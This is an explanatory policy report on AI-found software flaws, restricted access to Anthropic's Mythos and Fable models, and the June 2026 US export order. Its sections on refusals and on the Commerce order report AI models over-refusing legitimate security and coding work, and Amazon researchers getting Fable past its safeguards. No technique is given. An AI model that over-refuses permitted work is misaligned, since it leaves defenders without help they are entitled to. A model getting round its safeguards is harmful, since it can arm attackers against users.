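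Many of the additional flaws were serious, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that can be detected only by understanding what the software is meant to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that show up as crashes. The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

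Mosk found no such difference when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging. But the Chinese firms are an awkward comparison because most are far smaller, they follow stricter disclosure rules, and five companies, three of them router makers, account for about two thirds of their flaws. When Mosk instead compared Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from other countries, including the United States, the increase was only about 40%. He had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access afterward. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

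It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos. Flaws credited to a Glasswing firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But these made up only a third of the increase, or two fifths if Mosk included flaws with no named finder in the firm's advisories. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credits in 2024. Some may have come from Anthropic or from partners searching each other's code, but many outsiders were probably using public AI models. If they concentrated on large American vendors, Mosk's method would count part of their work as an effect of Mythos.

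#### Repairs and attacks

The extra flaws did not visibly slow down repairs. Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass other people's fixes on to users. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Thousands of flaws that outsiders could not count may therefore have been waiting for repair.

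Mosk found that after the launch, the chance that attackers were already exploiting a Glasswing firm's flaw when it became public (a zero-day attack) fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the other large firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so these figures do not mean that attacks fell by the same amount.

Before the launch, the 13 firms together published roughly 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these (1.7%) within three months. If the total rises by two thirds to about 630 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0%. Mosk acknowledges that the share can fall this way without any drop in exploitation, and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established". He also found no sign that attackers were exploiting the additional flaws, which had been a reasonable fear.

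Criminals had probably prepared many of the summer's exploits before April, so early repairs could still prevent later attacks. The Glasswing firms had only about four zero-days a month, too few to reveal even a large drop within six months. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches.

#### Outside researchers

Mosk also followed the outside researchers and teams who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had worked elsewhere. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had switched to other vendors' code rather than stopped reporting.

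This probably helped users of the other vendors' software, and Mosk sees it as a way for the benefits of Mythos to spread beyond the firms that had it. But the change was small, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing firms' code every two years per researcher among the 981 who had done most of their work on that code. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Mosk also had no data on what the researchers earned, so someone who moved from a large vendor with a generous bounty to a small one that pays nothing would look just as productive in his figures.

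### Complaints about who gets access

The shift in outside researchers' work gives some support to the broader complaint that AI companies now decide who can compete in security and who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that limiting access would concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. The think tank conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but feared that less well-meaning companies would copy the restriction.

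Anthropic's choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of users can install the patch. But such patches do little for a small water company with old, badly configured equipment. Meserole expects AI attacks to hit small operators especially hard, because skilled attackers used to think they weren't worth the effort.

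The rule against Chinese companies has a similar gap. Mosk compares it to an export control set by a private firm. Attackers gather infected routers and cameras, many of them Chinese-made, into large networks, so leaving flaws in these devices unpatched can harm people anywhere. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies need to keep a decisive lead in AI. That argument supports denying Chinese firms direct use of the model, but not leaving flaws in their routers unreported.

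Both companies say they want to widen access. In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services. The company's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asked governments to speed up trusted access and said that "no single company should control the future". Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. In October Anthropic was still choosing the users itself, with the US government's help for the top tier.

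#### Refusals

People without trusted access complain that the public models refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios in June that the company had been deliberately conservative with Fable 5, and that its safeguards would catch some legitimate security work. Even approved users should expect some refusals, according to Anthropic's programme rules.

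*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into one attack. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. The same model completed 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Daybreak Red users. Blue membership therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work, but OpenAI intends it for more defensive tasks, which the test did not cover.

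One request in the test was for a tool to get past the Mac's password store and decrypt Chrome's cookies, which can give someone access to the Mac user's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it. A company's testers might use the tool to check whether their alarms detect the theft, but a thief could use the same tool unchanged, so a model has to refuse both unless someone has vetted the person asking.

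A tester or a criminal who gets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machine. Testers who switch get a weaker tool, and the AI company can no longer see their work. It is unclear how many testers have switched. The argument against refusals is strongest for routine tasks that a weaker model handles well, because refusing those tasks inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody.

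#### Who sees the researchers' work

Trusted access also lets AI companies see other people's research. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. CyberScoop reported that some users were angry because they thought OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, replied that members could still keep their data out of training and that the company would use it only to prevent abuse.

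Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data for the same purpose. Monitoring is a reasonable condition for using a model that can write attacks. But a researcher's sessions may contain details of unpatched flaws, so OpenAI and Anthropic could end up with the kind of central store that critics feared in Gold Eagle and the EU's reporting rules. Both companies also sell security products, which gives researchers another reason to want a firm promise about how the data will be used.

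### How long the lead lasts

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get something as good. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor how people use it, so the time defenders have depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones.

According to Mosk's summary of AISI's July 2026 estimate, two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, did about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

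If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model should have matched it between August and early November 2026. But Epoch AI thought Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, which would move the date for that skill to between March and June 2027. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which is much the same period. These estimates are rough, since a model can match another on a test and still do worse against real software.

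Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could shorten the wait. Meserole warned that it passes on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Keeping Mythos from the public probably slows distillation because fewer people can collect its answers, but that benefit shrinks as Anthropic admits more users.

Defenders have also gained newer models since then. In November OpenAI said that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and written exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. Shao reports that researchers wrote more than five times as many Linux exploits with GPT-6 Cyber as they had in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a few Daybreak Red customers, with extra identity checks.

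According to CyberScoop, the software's developers have patched all the flaws OpenAI reported in this work. Many open-source projects are much slower, as the low fix rates for other AI-found flaws show. CyberScoop also cited a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. A few more months of restricted access would help large vendors that can turn reports into patches quickly. Volunteer projects with a year's worth of reports waiting would probably benefit more from money and people to write the repairs.

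## The June 2026 export order and the security researchers' letter

Anthropic had decided on its own who could use Mythos, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Security researchers, including several veterans of earlier fights with governments, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The government lifted the order within three weeks, though probably not because of the letter.

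### From release to return

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The order also asked AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

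On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly got Fable to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

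The next day, Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

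Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

### The government's case

Officials made their case mostly through anonymous remarks to reporters. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public version. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports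 that an unnamed White House official told Politico the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort".

At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, and one person familiar with their thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". They did not consider other companies' models a threat, because none reached Mythos' level.

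Anthropic's own warnings support this case. For two months it had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and it released Fable only a week after writing that its safeguards were not yet strong enough. Almost immediately, a major partner reported a weakness in the new safeguards, which gave officials good reason to worry.

Government officials were already unhappy about foreign access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company's access soon after the government asked. But officials had threatened export controls over the matter, and the NSA was pressing for emergency controls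 before Fable came out.

Officials had export controls in mind before Amazon reported anything, which makes the "last resort" claim harder to accept in full. This history also helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable's safeguards was a poor reason to take Mythos away from vetted partners, who were supposed to have a less restricted model.

The two sides also disagree about what happened that Friday. Anthropic's sources say the 90-minute warning came without any details of the threat. They first told Axios that the government had known about Fable's release and had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from Anthropic, that officials had explicitly approved the release. There is no public record of the conversations to check either claim against.

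Others suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether something other than national security was behind it. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists the Pentagon quarrel, the Korean company and the jailbreak as rival explanations and doubts that anyone will learn which was decisive. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, so officials were probably not acting from spite alone. Unlike the order to Anthropic, though, this was a request, and it came before the model launched.

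### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law was easiest to apply when something crossed a border, but Fable stayed on its servers. Customers sent it text and received text back.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

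Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Applying this rule requires deciding what Anthropic released. Rozenshtein thinks the rules fit the model's weights best, but only some of Anthropic's employees handle those. Dangerous answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build attack tools, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute. It is much less clear that using the model is itself an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, presumably because members doubted that existing law covered it.

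Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes further. In 2016 Commerce wrote that potential access to a technology does not release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, as Anthropic has complained. But the rule on foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled code, even though an engineer can slowly reconstruct part of the source code from it. If that possibility does not make compiled code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of slowly copying Fable through its answers should make access to Fable one.

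Commerce also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, although its order covered citizens of every allied country too. Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, as encryption companies had in the 1990s when they depended on officials for licences.

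### The letter and its signers

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the researchers' letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It appeared on a website called "Free Fable" on Monday 15 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signers by Sunday evening. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* reported "30-plus" on Monday, perhaps from an earlier copy. In July the Atlantic Council put the number at more than a hundred.

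Several signers had been in earlier disputes. Chris Wysopal had testified to the Senate as Weld Pond of the L0pht. The recording industry had threatened Edward Felten over a scientific paper, and customs officers had investigated Philip Zimmermann over his encryption program. Katie Moussouris had helped rewrite the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. Michael Daniel, by contrast, had defended the government's right to keep some flaws secret when he worked for President Obama.

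Many signers also had a commercial interest. Wysopal co-founded the software-testing company Veracode, Joe Levy runs the security company Sophos, and Moussouris' company helps clients deal with vulnerability reports. Others worked at Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia, which was a Glasswing launch partner. These signers were well placed to know what defenders had lost, but they were also customers who wanted access to a product restored.

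A more serious weakness is that hardly any of the signers had seen the evidence. Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her, and that her colleagues had signed without reading it. They nevertheless wrote that Commerce had acted "without any real risk to justify it". The signers could judge the government's procedure themselves, but they depended on Anthropic and Moussouris for the technical facts.

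### What the models could do

The signers wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

This seems to be right for Amazon's finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Fable had also written a demonstration exploit for one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could write one too, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted this result, but it named the models, so anyone at Amazon or in the government who had the report could repeat the test.

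"Not uniquely good" is wrong if it describes the whole class of models. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The older Mythos Preview had already scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

The signers also complained that Commerce had taken "the best models away from defenders", which is hard to reconcile with their first claim. If Fable and Mythos were no better than their rivals, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 and lost little. But a way past the safeguards of the best models might have given attackers capabilities they didn't already have.

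Both claims can be true if Fable and Mythos are considered separately. Stamos told Axios that Fable could demonstrate that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could go on to build a complete attack by themselves. On that account, Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so vetted defenders lost their best tool. Officials mistakenly judged Fable by what Mythos could do.

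The government could reply that it was worried about the next jailbreak. Fable contains the full model, and only the safeguards restrict it. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably find one eventually. The company relied on several layers of defence and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could trace misuse. A small flaw found within two days is evidence, though weak, that larger ones exist. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

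### What defenders lost

The signers argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Criminals could still use other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had just used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware. Moussouris wrote that Chinese developers, who train their models partly on the answers of American ones, kept using GPT-5.5.

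However, Anthropic had shut Fable down for everyone, so attackers lost it too. Defenders also lost less than the letter's signers suggested. The signers noted that Fable's safeguards were so aggressive that they had become a "source of humor" on launch day, and a model that refuses routine security questions is not much help to a security team.

Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, although Glasswing partners had been able to use it for only three days. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have measured how many repairs the order delayed.

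Foreign defenders were worse off. The EU negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Every organisation on the 26 June list was American, and when Lutnick lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic agreed to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations for the time being. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. Flaws in the software used by European hospitals and power companies can affect Americans too, if only because American organisations often run the same software.

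The letter's next argument was that rivals were only months behind. This was roughly right for open-weight models, though Mythos' lead in exploiting flaws was probably longer than its lead in other skills. But the argument doesn't show that a restriction is useless, because Glasswing was meant to use a lead of a few months by giving defenders the model first. Commerce wasted part of that lead, because for two weeks defenders couldn't use the new model either.

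### Time to fix the problem

The signers asked regulators to consult industry and academic experts and to make AI rules through a democratic process. They also asked for open enforcement, with "appropriate time given to remediate", and for restrictions no broader than public safety required.

This is the strongest part of the letter. Anthropic got 90 minutes rather than the 90 days that software vendors commonly get to repair a flaw. The company trained a new filter in less than three weeks and, by its own figures, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A 30-day deadline might have produced the same repair without a shutdown.

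The comparison with software is limited because a developer can switch off a hosted model at once, while users of flawed software must either stop using it or keep running it until a patch arrives. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks described, leaving Fable online for a month would have been reckless, and no public rule-making could have finished in time.

The Atlantic Council proposes letting officials act quickly in an emergency, but requiring them to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the time limit would not have affected them. But officials would have had to explain in their written finding why a result that weaker models could reproduce was an emergency. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to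 block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

Such a law would need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The problem is that the companies would be judged by a scale they drafted themselves, and the government is not obliged to use it.

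### Moussouris' argument from earlier export controls

Moussouris compared the order with two older mistakes. The 1990s encryption rules had left weak options in browsers for years, and the 2013 Wassenaar rules on intrusion software had accidentally covered vulnerability reports. Both times, she argued, governments tried to keep a dual-use technology from their enemies and mainly weakened their own side. She thought the June order did the same, because the behaviour that alarmed officials was part of how defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. Removing that ability, she wrote, would make the model worse at defence.

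The Wassenaar comparison is closer because officials again restricted a skill that attackers and defenders share. Wassenaar's members remedied this by exempting information exchanged with people who could fix a flaw. That remedy is harder to apply to a model, because the company cannot tell who is asking for help unless it has vetted its users.

Her encryption comparison is weaker. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while Mythos can also write attacks. And the weak ciphers stayed in use because thousands of companies never removed them from their servers, whereas Anthropic can loosen a filter on its own machines at any time.

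In early July, Moussouris complained in a second post for Luta Security that the order's effects had outlasted it. Anthropic admits the new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable then passes the flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, she wrote, so this is what they are left with. She also expected other American developers to tighten their safeguards so that the government would not single them out.

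Anthropic has not published how many extra false alarms the filter causes, so the size of the harm is unknown. Outsiders also can't easily check her prediction about other developers, who were already refusing many hacking requests. Anthropic had set Fable's safeguards unusually tight before the order, so it is partly to blame for the refusals. But she is right about the new filter. Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, then blocked it while negotiating for its model's return.

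### Why the government lifted the order

Lutnick is not known to have credited the researchers in writing. In his letter of 26 June, he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. When he lifted the remaining controls, he listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and a share of its computing power.

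These terms are close to the opposite of what the signers wanted. They had argued that nothing dangerous needed fixing, but officials lifted the controls only after Anthropic made a fix. The agreement was also private, although the signers had asked for public rules. Talks had begun before the letter appeared. Some officials were hostile to Anthropic's outside supporters, and according to Axios, one complaint was that the company had enlisted a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

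The letter may still have helped. It gave reporters and members of Congress a technical case against the order from people with long records in security, and it made the controls more embarrassing to keep. Foreign governments and the technology industry were also pressing against the order, so the letter's effect can't be separated from theirs. Government testers may have mattered more. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that finding applied to the old safeguards, the government's own experts did not share Sacks' alarm.

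Researchers who opposed the Wassenaar rules in 2015 had a published proposal to criticise and 60 days to comment, and they eventually gained seats on the American delegation. By contrast, the June 2026 order came in a confidential letter from Lutnick to one company, which Bloomberg published four days after he sent it. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, learned of the order when the public did.

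### Licensing without published rules

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

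Critics say this is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order was always going to work this way, regardless of its wording. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to Trump, fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give a political party early access. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

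The description is fair even though no law requires a licence. OpenAI could have refused the request, but the government had just taken a rival's main product off the market in an afternoon. An official had told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An ordinary licensing law would at least set out what standard companies had to meet and how they could appeal.

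The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records. A coalition from the left and right also asked the administration to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In mid-September, the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little information in them.

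*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy two months earlier.

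Some secrecy is reasonable. The NSA runs the tests that determine which models the framework covers, and publishing them could show attackers what to ask for or help developers train their models to pass. The Atlantic Council accepts this but argues that the grounds for restricting a model should be public. Security researchers need to know those grounds too, because Anthropic now invites outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne and has promised to notify the government of significant ones. Without that knowledge, they cannot tell whether a report will lead to a better filter or to another shutdown.
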